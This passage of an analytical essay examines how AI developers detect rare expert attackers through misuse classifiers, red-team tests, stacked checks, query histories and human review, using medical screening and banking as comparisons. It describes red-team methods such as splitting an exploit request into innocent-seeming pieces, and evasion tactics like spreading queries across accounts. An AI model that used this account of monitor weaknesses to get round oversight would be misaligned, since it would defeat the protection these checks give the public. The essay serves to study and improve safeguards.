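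These complaints may be consistent with the outside test, in which Fable 5 answered all 15 computer-security questions. The test used exam questions about concepts, while security engineers mostly ask for help with code and live systems. Fifteen questions are also too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate.

Anthropic accepted more false alarms in exchange for higher recall when it introduced a new classifier in July. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The technique exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Honest programmers therefore faced more false alarms so that Anthropic could close a gap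 that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new.

By September Anthropic had reduced the false alarms. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5 does. It will look for flaws in source code for any user, but it still refuses to look for them in compiled programs, where the user typically has no access to the source code, because Anthropic considers that work more often offensive.

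### Miss rates on skilled attackers

None of these figures measures how often classifiers miss expert attackers. Red-team tests, in which a developer invites people to break its safeguards, come closest, but they mostly measure how much effort a break takes. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the system with the 0.05% refusal rate and found one serious jailbreak, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions. If real attackers found such methods at the same rate, someone who tried for 100 hours would have about a 6% chance of success. Because this estimate rests on a single success, the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.15% to 27%.

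Those testers were also trying to extract answers that the rules plainly forbid. An expert attacker may prefer to ask for things that the rules allow. In a test of Fable 5.1 that Anthropic describes, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for publicly known flaws. In 10 sessions, its testers divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only after a weaker model supplied critical steps.

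Anthropic's policy permits each of those requests, so none counts as missed in-scope content. Anthropic expects that models weaker than Fable 5.1 could produce comparable results on their own. If so, allowing such requests adds little risk, but the system card gives no measurement to support that expectation.

Another outside firm, Gray Swan, tested the same model with an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on 2 of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes on 100 harmful questions implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 3% for questions and attacks of that kind. An automated attacker trained to find jailbreaks is useful for testing the block, but it is a poor substitute for a trained virologist who already knows most of the answer and needs one missing step.

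Outsiders can measure false alarms more easily than misses. Anyone with an account can send a classifier 120 harmless exam questions. To measure misses, a tester has to send realistic harmful requests, and few people can convincingly imitate an expert attacker's request or judge whether the answer would help the attacker. Mariaccia and colleagues compared eleven systems but left out the large companies' in-house monitors, which they could not access. GPT-4 had the best overall score of the eleven, and its likelihood ratio was only about 58. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 18.9%.

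A developer could roughly estimate the unreported miss rate by recruiting several hundred working virologists, giving half of them a harmful goal to pursue through plausible professional questions, and publishing the share of people flagged in each half. This would compare attackers with honest members of the same profession. A few hundred people would be enough for that estimate but too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. To show that the classifier flags fewer than 1 in 30,000 honest virologists, the developer would need to test about 90,000 of them without a single flag, far more than such a study could recruit.

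## Can a second test or a longer record restore precision?

Doctors usually follow a positive screening result with a more specific test that would be too slow or expensive to give to everyone. In England's breast screening programme in 2023–24, doctors referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677 of them, according to NHS England (2025). Screening alone therefore had a precision of 24%, and the further checks cleared the remaining 52,000 or so women.

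Improving the first stage alone may raise precision much less. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in another national programme, first-stage precision was 14.9% when radiologists worked without AI and 17.9% when they used it.

Breast cancer is far more common than expert attackers are likely to be. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 9 cancers per 1,000 women screened. HIV testing in a low-risk population is a closer comparison. Gou, Gao and colleagues (*HIV testing algorithm using fourth generation reagents*, 2025) analysed 380,390 samples from a women's and children's hospital, of which about 1 in 3,100 was truly positive. Staff retested samples that first tested positive with two other fourth-generation tests, then used supplementary tests to settle the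 result.

| Stage | Positive samples | False positives among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 555 | 433 | 22% |
| Retests | 256 | 134 | 48% |
| Supplementary tests | 122 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is 100% by definition, because the supplementary tests decided which samples counted as true positives.

### Three tests in the million-user example

Suppose a developer copies this procedure and acts only against users whom every test flags. Suppose also that each test catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users, and that the tests' errors are independent.

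| Tests that flag the user | Attackers remaining | Innocent users remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Each flag multiplies the odds that an expert is an attacker by 99, so flags from three mediocre tests raise the odds as much as a flag from one extraordinarily good test. The three tests together miss few attackers because each has high recall. If each caught only 70% of attackers, only 34% would be flagged by all three.

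How much a second test helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. The second test is applied only to users the first one flagged, so its false-positive rate among those users determines how many innocent users remain. If both tests tend to flag the same innocent users, that rate can be far above 1%.

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent users remaining | Precision |
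|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 31% | 3,100 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The 31% comes from the HIV study, where the retests repeated 134 of the first test's 433 false alarms. The first test had a false-positive rate of 0.11%. If the retests had the same rate and their errors were independent of the first test's, they would have repeated about one false alarm at most.

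Results have varied across other HIV programmes. *A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm* describes 6,461 pregnant women in Japan, of whom 27 tested positive. A second test cleared the 26 who did not have HIV and was positive for the one who did, so precision rose from 3.7% to 100%. But 26 false alarms is a small sample, and the second test might still repeat up to about 11% of false alarms.

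*HIV serology false positivity among expatriates from Africa* reports the opposite result for 11 people tested in Oman. Several screening tests and the confirmatory test wrongly indicated HIV in all of them. Antibodies against another infection, such as the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, may have set off the tests. If so, repeating tests that react to the same antibodies would not correct the error. A test for the virus's genetic material correctly came back negative.

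In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that every country require three consecutive positive tests for an HIV diagnosis. WHO (2023) warns that the precision of a two-test strategy drops considerably when fewer than 5% of the people tested have HIV, which is now the case in most testing services.

### Why AI classifiers repeat each other's mistakes

A developer could easily add a second classifier that applies the same rule to the same request. Suppose the first classifier flagged 10,000 innocent people, of whom 5,000 are virologists whose requests do fall under the rule and 5,000 are random mistakes. The second classifier clears 99% of the mistakes, leaving 50, but it flags all the virologists again because it applies the rule correctly. About 5,050 innocent people remain, and precision is 0.2%. A third classifier would remove nearly all of the last 50, but precision would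 still be about 0.2%.

Staged classifiers can therefore cut scope errors sharply but still flag honest experts. Adding more classifiers can't exceed the total variation limit either, because together they are one classifier applied to the same text.

Classifiers built by different companies may also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

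Those models were not misuse classifiers, and the 60% can't replace the 50% in the example because it describes which wrong answer two models choose. A developer needs to know how often the second classifier errs on requests that the first got wrong. The developer could measure this by running the second classifier on requests that the first flagged from users the developer has good reason to think innocent.

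Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistakes. If a developer asks a language model to check a classifier's flags, the model may likewise approve the classifier's mistakes.

Evidence from outside the request would be more independent. A developer could check whether a user's claimed employer has any record of them, whether their publications match the project, or whether the owner of a computer system has authorised them to attack it. Such a check can be useful even if it is much less sensitive than a classifier. Suppose 60% of attackers fail an employment check, compared with 2% of the innocent people whom the first classifier flagged. About 6 attackers and 200 innocent people remain, for a precision of 3%. This is fifteen times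 the second classifier's precision, although the check misses four attackers and would miss more if most expert attackers had genuine jobs.

### Adding up evidence from many queries

A developer can also collect weak evidence from many queries. If the queries are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each one. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

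log odds after n queries = log odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Here LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first query, and so on. Even odds have a logarithm of 0. In the million-user example, the starting odds of 1 to 99,999 have a logarithm of about −11.5, so the record must supply about 11.5 units of evidence to reach even odds. A flag from the usual detector supplies 4.6 units, the logarithm of 99.

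A query adds 0.1 units if it is about 10% more common among attackers than among legitimate experts. If an attacker's queries add 0.1 units each on average, the odds that he is an attacker reach even after about 115 queries, or six weeks at 1,000 queries a year. At 0.001 units each, it takes about 11,500 queries, or eleven and a half years at the same rate.

Unflagged queries count too, because they lower the odds that the user is an attacker. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an attacker's queries and 1% of an honest expert's. A flag adds 0.69 units and an unflagged query subtracts 0.01. The attacker's record gains only about 0.004 units per query on average, so it takes about 2,900 queries to reach even odds.

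Honest experts can build up a suspicious record by chance, but rarely one this suspicious. Across honest experts, the likelihood ratio of a whole record averages at most 1. So at most 1 in 100,000 of them can have a ratio of 100,000 or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. In the example, that is at most about ten innocent people.

This protection fails if the developer treats related queries as independent. Suppose attackers are 10% more likely than other virologists to study bird flu. A user's first question about bird flu adds 0.1 units. If she works on nothing else, her next 114 questions give the developer no new information and should add nothing. A developer that adds 0.1 units for each will conclude that she has an even chance of being an attacker, when her true odds are about 1 to 90,000. It would conclude the same about every other bird flu researcher who asked as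 many questions.

Attackers can also keep their records short. Someone who spreads 115 queries evenly over five accounts has only 23 queries on each. Unless the developer can link the accounts, each one reaches only 2.3 units at 0.1 units per query, which gives odds of about 1 to 10,000.

### Waiting before acting on an alarm

Once evidence accumulates, a developer has to decide when to act. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, studied this question for computer networks where few users are hackers. Acting on every alarm wastes effort because most alarms are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. They proposed waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after an alarm before acting on it.

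They calculated the optimal waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions when each affects the later ones. Because the optimal policy is hard to use in many real systems, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy, which usually means one that looks only one step ahead. In simulations it behaved much like the optimal policy. It also did better than two common alternatives, the Bayes policy and m-strike policies (which act after a fixed number of alarms).

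An m-strike policy, under which the developer acts once a user has m flags, can greatly improve precision when errors are independent. In the earlier case, every user sends 1,000 harmless queries a year, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Each attacker also sends 20 harmful queries, and the classifier catches half of those.

| Flags needed in a year | Attackers caught | Innocent users caught | Precision |
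|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 632,000 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 10 | 80,000 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 3,600 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8.7 | 10 | 46% |

An innocent user averages one flag a year and very rarely gets eight, while an attacker averages about ten. But waiting doesn't help if the false alarms all fall on the 1,000 users (1 in 1,000) whose ordinary work the classifier always flags. They all quickly collect eight flags, and precision is 0.9%. The table's figures also depend on the classifier flagging harmful queries 500 times as often as harmless ones, which is unrealistic if expert attackers ask the same questions as their colleagues.

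### What happened with suicide prediction

Attempts to predict suicide suggest that even rich records may not make up for a low base rate. Health systems hold years of diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, and researchers can check their predictions against death records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most models, no more than 1% of the people predicted to die by suicide did so.

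The models find people at higher risk. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. But only about 1 in 385 patients with those scores (0.26%) died by suicide within 90 days.

Newer methods have not changed this much. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. One study reported a ratio above 850, but two others that covered similar patients over the same 90 days found ratios of 11 and 13. The review calculated the precision of a model with a ratio of 10 in different groups:

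| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds in the million-user example from 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 10,000. Spittal and colleagues judged the algorithms too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment and recommended that hospitals assess and support every patient who comes in after self-harm. They also found that most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

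More detailed records improved precision only slightly in a study of suicide prediction. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used data from 25.8 million visits to compare a simpler regression, with about 100 predictors, to models with about 1,500, including the timing and frequency of events over the previous five years. Among the 1% of mental health visits with the highest scores, the simpler model predicted suicide attempts with 10.4% precision, and a combination of three detailed models reached 11.1%.

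The three models were a regression, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a neural network. Combining them raised the accuracy index from 0.853, for the best single model, to 0.858. The methods apparently detected much the same patterns in the same records, so a developer that combines several classifiers on one conversation should expect a similarly small gain.

Adding doctors' notes and social information doesn't restore precision either. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* used both in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Flagging the 5% of patients at highest predicted risk caught 34% to 45% of suicides, depending on how many days ahead the model predicted, but precision was between 0.2% and 1.6%.

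Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They identified five models that performed well on new data, although researchers had tested only 8% of the 167 models in the review on such data. Good performance of this kind is compatible with low precision. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 1% risk and one dies, its estimate was right even though 99 survived. Such an estimate can still justify a mild response. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic analysis that found safety planning and a telephone call worth the cost even at 0.07% precision.

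Misuse may be easier to detect than suicide is to predict in one respect, because an attacker already has a purpose that might show in his records, whereas a patient may not yet have decided anything. But researchers had 249,000 cases of suicide and self-harm to learn from, while AI developers have hardly any confirmed cases of expert attackers in biology.

### The price of a longer record

To accumulate evidence about a user, a developer has to keep either the user's queries or a running score derived from them. Anthropic's default 30-day retention period for Mythos would hold about 82 queries from someone who sends 1,000 a year. If each query from an attacker added 0.1 units of evidence, those 82 would raise the odds that the user is an attacker to about 1 to 27, but at 0.001 units each they would raise the odds by less than a tenth. Keeping only a score would take less storage and expose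 less private information, but an investigator couldn't check the queries to see why the score was high.

Nearly all the stored records would belong to innocent people. A virologist's queries may contain unpublished results, and a security engineer's may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. An archive of such queries would be valuable to the people the developer is trying to stop. Some honest experts would reasonably refuse to use a model that kept their queries.

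Waiting also gives an attacker time to get what he needs. If 20 queries are enough, and each supplies 0.1 units of evidence, he will have all his answers while the odds that he is an attacker are still only 1 to 13,500. He has no reason to send the 95 more queries it would take to make the odds even.

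## What do human reviewers add when real attackers are rare?

In the million-user example, the detector flags about 10,000 people, of whom 9.9 are attackers. If a specialist spends 30 minutes on each file, the whole queue takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. That comes to about 500 hours per attacker, assuming the specialist recognises every one.

Thirty minutes is an invented figure and probably too short for a hard case. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Reading 3,000 of them at 20 seconds each would take almost 17 hours.

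Few people could do this work well. A virologist can tell whether an experiment is normal for the field, but judging what it would add to a weapon takes biodefence experience, and checking the user's employer and funding takes an investigator. There are few virologists, and most presumably want to do research. A working virologist may also compete with the users whose files she would read, so they have reason to object to her seeing their unpublished results.

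### Why people miss rare targets

Even a qualified reviewer may pass an attacker's file, because people tend to miss what they seldom find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also answered that there was no tool much more quickly when tools were rare. In a 2007 experiment with realistic baggage X-rays, volunteers missed 20% of targets when half of the images contained one and 46% when 2% did.

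Professionals also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were visible to radiologists who expected to see cancer.

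The radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. They also raised false alarms on fewer of the normal mammograms, 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. An alarm in the clinic was only slightly stronger evidence of cancer, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 compared with 3.3 in the laboratory.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. They doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to concentrate when they believed the patients were real.

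Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained baggage screeners also miss rare targets. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of X-rays, with weapons rare in every set except the fourth. They spotted weapons better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

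How rare each kind of target is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has seen several attempts to obtain ricin might recognise the next one but miss a new kind of weapon.

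Not every experiment finds a prevalence effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed the "absent" key out of habit. In later work, however, corrections helped only marginally when the search was difficult, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*.

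In a 2003 study, Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But when they reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. This would be consistent with radiologists being able to distinguish disease equally well at any prevalence but demanding more evidence of it when they expect it to be rare.

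### From images to case files

All these experiments used pictures, and reading a case file is a different task. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while a reviewer has half an hour, so hasty keystrokes can't explain much of what a reviewer misses. Expectation and attention could still cause misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention. A reviewer who has read 500 innocent files in a row may well skim the next one.

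Rarity could also make reviewers raise more false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the prevalence effect with a tendency to widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. A reviewer who never sees obvious weapons work might start to mistake ordinary virology for it.

If reviewers miss 30% of the attackers in their queue, as the radiologists did with cancers, they catch about 6.9 of the 9.9 flagged attackers, and recall for the whole system falls from 99% to 69%. Recall could be even lower, because attackers make up only 0.1% of the queue, a tenth of the share of cancers in the mammography experiment.

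In exchange, reviewers clear innocent people. How much this raises precision depends on how often they wrongly confirm a flag:

| Innocent files that reviewers wrongly confirm | Innocent people remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 41% |

The radiologists' false-alarm rate in the clinic corresponds to the top row. Misuse reviewers would have to wrongly flag innocent people about 200 times less often to match the bottom row.

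An independent second test before review would make the reviewers' job easier. If it cut the queue to about 110 people, 9.8 of them attackers, the review would take 55 hours. Attackers would then make up 9% of the files. When targets were about that common, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 19% of them without corrections.

### Banks that report too much

American banks have run a similar system for money laundering since 1996. They must file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions look suspicious, and the rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't work around them. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency that forwards them to investigators.

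Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, compares the numbers of reports and prosecutions. Reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. With casinos and money transmitters included, the total reached several hundred thousand a year. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and stayed below 2,000 a year throughout. Even if every prosecution had begun with a separate report, well under 1% of the reports from 2003 would have led to one.

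That share is a poor measure of how useful the reports were. The prosecution figures count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out a report that helped convict someone of drug trafficking. One case may also draw on dozens of reports, and another may begin without any. The figures are also two decades old, so they can't show how the system performs now.

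Takáts explains the pattern with a model of a bank and a government. The bank monitors each transaction and gets a high or low signal of whether the transaction is laundering. The government can't see the signal and knows only whether the bank filed a report. If the government later proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. The bank isn't fined for a needless report and loses only the effort of filing it.

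Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 transactions, the signal is high for 9 of the 10 that are laundering and for 99 of the 990 that are legal. If the bank reports only these 108, about 8% of its reports are correct. One case of laundering remains among the other 892 transactions, and the bank will report those as well if:

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

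The chance of laundering is 1 in 892. If the government would uncover 10% of unreported cases and a report costs $50, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds $446,000. It then files 1,000 reports, of which 1% are correct. The likelihood ratio of a report has fallen from 9 to 1, so investigators would do just as well choosing transactions at random, a problem Takáts calls "crying wolf".

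In the model, prosecutions first rise with the fine, because without fines the bank wouldn't monitor, and then fall once the fine is high enough that the bank reports indiscriminately. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate harder, and that alone makes it riskier for the bank to leave a case unreported.

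The American figures fit the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed inspection data to compare banks' reporting before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities then intervened in some way, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Both findings could be right if the pressure on Italian banks was still below the level at which indiscriminate reporting begins.

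A reviewer at an AI company may face the same incentives as a bank. If her employer would blame her for clearing an attacker but never for escalating an innocent virologist's file, she has good reason to escalate doubtful cases. If she escalates all 10,000, her review adds no information beyond the classifier's flag.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could read the 10,000 files faster and more cheaply than specialists. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on a similar job. Programmers download software packages from PyPI, a public repository, and attackers sometimes upload packages there that steal data. Each model read the same 103 files, 10 of them malicious, under various prompts and settings.

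The models usually caught the malicious files but raised many false alarms. Recall was below 50% in only 1.6% of the configurations, while precision was below 50% in 51% of them.

A model that caught all 10 malicious files with a precision of 50% would have wrongly flagged 10 of the 93 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 11%. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI contains about 73 safe packages for each malicious one. At that ratio, the model's precision would fall to 11%. In the queue of 10,000 flagged users, it would fall to 0.9%, assuming the model classifies people as accurately as it classifies code.

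The best model, GPT-4.1, did much better. It was the only proprietary model in the test and made no mistakes in eight of its ten configurations. Newer models may do at least as well. But by the rule of three, having no false alarms on 93 safe files shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below about 3%.

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to identify what made each malicious package dangerous. The models recognised familiar code patterns but often missed signs that depended on context or the author's intent. They couldn't distinguish a legitimate feature from an attack if the program did what its documentation described, and an expert attacker's file presents the same difficulty.

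Ryan and colleagues recommend that language models do the initial sorting and that a person confirm every flagged package before anyone acts. In the million-user example, a model with an 11% false-positive rate would cut the specialists' work from 5,000 hours to about 540 if its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's. Because language models often make the same mistakes, the real saving would probably be smaller. Specialists would also never see any attacker the model cleared.

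### Planted cases, ranking and feedback

A developer can measure how many attackers its reviewers miss by planting files whose answers it already knows. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use their method for this purpose. Fifty planted cases are enough for a rough estimate. If reviewers missed 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 18% to 45%.

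Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets scattered through the task reduced misses when people learned afterwards whether they had answered correctly. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind was planted, so reviewers might improve little at finding a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

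The developer would also need many plausible files. To make harmful cases 10% of the queue, it would have to plant about 1,100, which would add 550 hours of review. Planting 90 would add only 45 hours, but harmful cases would then make up 1% of the queue, the level at which the radiologists missed 30% of cancers. Even in airports, artificial threat images may not yet look real enough to change how common screeners think threats are, according to CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from a British security research centre.

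Ranking files by risk would let specialists start where attackers are most likely. In the study of mental health visits, the top-scoring 5% accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. If a ranking of the 10,000 flagged users worked as well, the top 500 files would contain about 4.8 attackers, and specialists could read them in 250 hours. If they missed 30% of those attackers, they would find about 3.3. But no comparable result exists for expert attackers, and the text that triggered the flags may contain little more information for ranking the files.

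Reviewers also need to learn whether their decisions were right. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists and airport screeners get partial feedback at best. A radiologist can at least learn the result of a biopsy, and a cancer she missed may show up on a later scan.

A reviewer of dual-use research often never learns whether her decision was right. If she bans a virologist, he leaves, and his leaving doesn't show what he intended. If she clears him and no attack follows, he may have been honest, or he may have failed, given up or not finished yet. Anthropic's five biology cases also remain unresolved in this way, even after investigation.

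A reviewer who doesn't learn which users were attackers can't check whether her judgements are calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often users turn out to be attackers. Suppose she gives each of 1,000 users a 1% chance of being an attacker. If she is well calibrated, about 10 of them are attackers. If none are, or 50 are, she won't find out from her daily work. A second reviewer's agreement doesn't show that her estimates are accurate either, because two virologists with the same training may share a mistaken idea of what an attacker looks like.

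Reviewers in cybersecurity get better feedback than those in biology because victims sometimes report attacks, which investigators can match to an account. In biology, a developer can still test reviewers on narrower questions that have answers, such as whether a laboratory exists, who funds it, and whether it employs the person who claims to work there.

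## When is it right to block or ban on weak evidence?

In the million-user example, a flagged user has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker. Whether a developer should act on such weak evidence depends on how much harm acting would prevent if the user is an attacker, and how much it would harm the user if they are innocent.

Call the probability that he is an attacker p, the harm averted H and the cost to an innocent user C. On average, acting does more good than harm when

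p × H > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ H

The left side is the odds that the user is an attacker. In the example these are 1 to 1,010, so acting is worthwhile if H is more than 1,010 times C. If a wrongful flag costs an innocent user $25 worth of time, stopping an attacker has to avert more than about $25,000 of harm. If a wrongful flag costs $10,000, the threshold is about $10 million.

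The developer should measure both quantities over the same period. One fallback might take ten minutes of a virologist's time, but 500 a year would take 83 hours.

### How much harm a block averts

The harm averted is smaller than the harm an attack could do, because many attacks fail and a blocked attacker can look for help elsewhere:

H = size of the harm × chance that the attack would succeed × chance that the block prevents it

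The last factor is the chance that the block stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. This chance is low if another model, a textbook or a colleague could give the attacker the same help. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

| Case | Size of harm | Chance of success | Chance that the block prevents it | Harm averted per attacker | Worth $25 per innocent user? | Worth $10,000? |
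|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | Yes | No |
| Another model gives similar help | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | No | No |
| Less capable attacker | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $10,000 | No | No |
| Worldwide epidemic | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $100 million | Yes | Yes |

In the starting case, the harm averted is only four times what is needed to justify a cost of $25 per innocent person blocked. Blocking would no longer be justified if its chance of preventing the attack were 0.2% instead of 1%. The same is true if attackers were 1 in 3 million users, because the detector would then flag about 30,000 innocent people per attacker, at a total cost of $750,000. Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of five, so two careful people can easily reach opposite answers.

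### Matching the response to the evidence

Expressed as a minimum probability, the rule is to act if p is greater than C ÷ (C + H). Suppose that acting against an attacker averts $1 million of harm, whichever response the developer chooses. This figure and the costs below are invented.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Minimum probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | $25 | 1 in 40,000 |
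| Request for more information | $100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human review of the conversations | $250 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Ban | $10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Report to the authorities | $500,000 | 1 in 3 |

If a flagged user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, the flag is enough to justify a fallback, a question or a review, but far too weak to justify a ban or a report.

A harsher response should also avert more harm than the milder one it replaces. If a fallback already averts $1 million in harm and a ban would avert only another $100,000, the developer needs about a 9% chance that the user is an attacker before the ban is worthwhile. Bans may avert little additional harm because people open new accounts. The operator Anthropic banned in the mosquito-borne virus case returned within days. But a ban could avert much more harm if it stopped an attacker from learning by trial and error which wordings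 get past the classifier.

In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) gave the US Senate similar advice about searching databases for terrorists. He recommended that a match justify only further screening or investigation and never automatically trigger serious consequences. The National Research Council had said much the same about failed polygraph tests.

### Payment cards

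Banks routinely act on weak evidence of card fraud. In the first half of 2023, 0.015% of card transactions in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or about 1 in 6,700, according to the trade publication The Paypers. That is 15 times the base rate in the million-user example, but still low enough to produce many false alarms.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold depends on how many false alarms a bank will accept. It flagged 1,141 of 4,064 fraudulent transactions and 190 of 114,044 legitimate ones, for a precision of 86%. But 3.4% of the transactions in that test set were fraudulent. If only 1 in 6,700 were, precision would be about 2.5%, with 40 legitimate transactions flagged for each fraudulent one.

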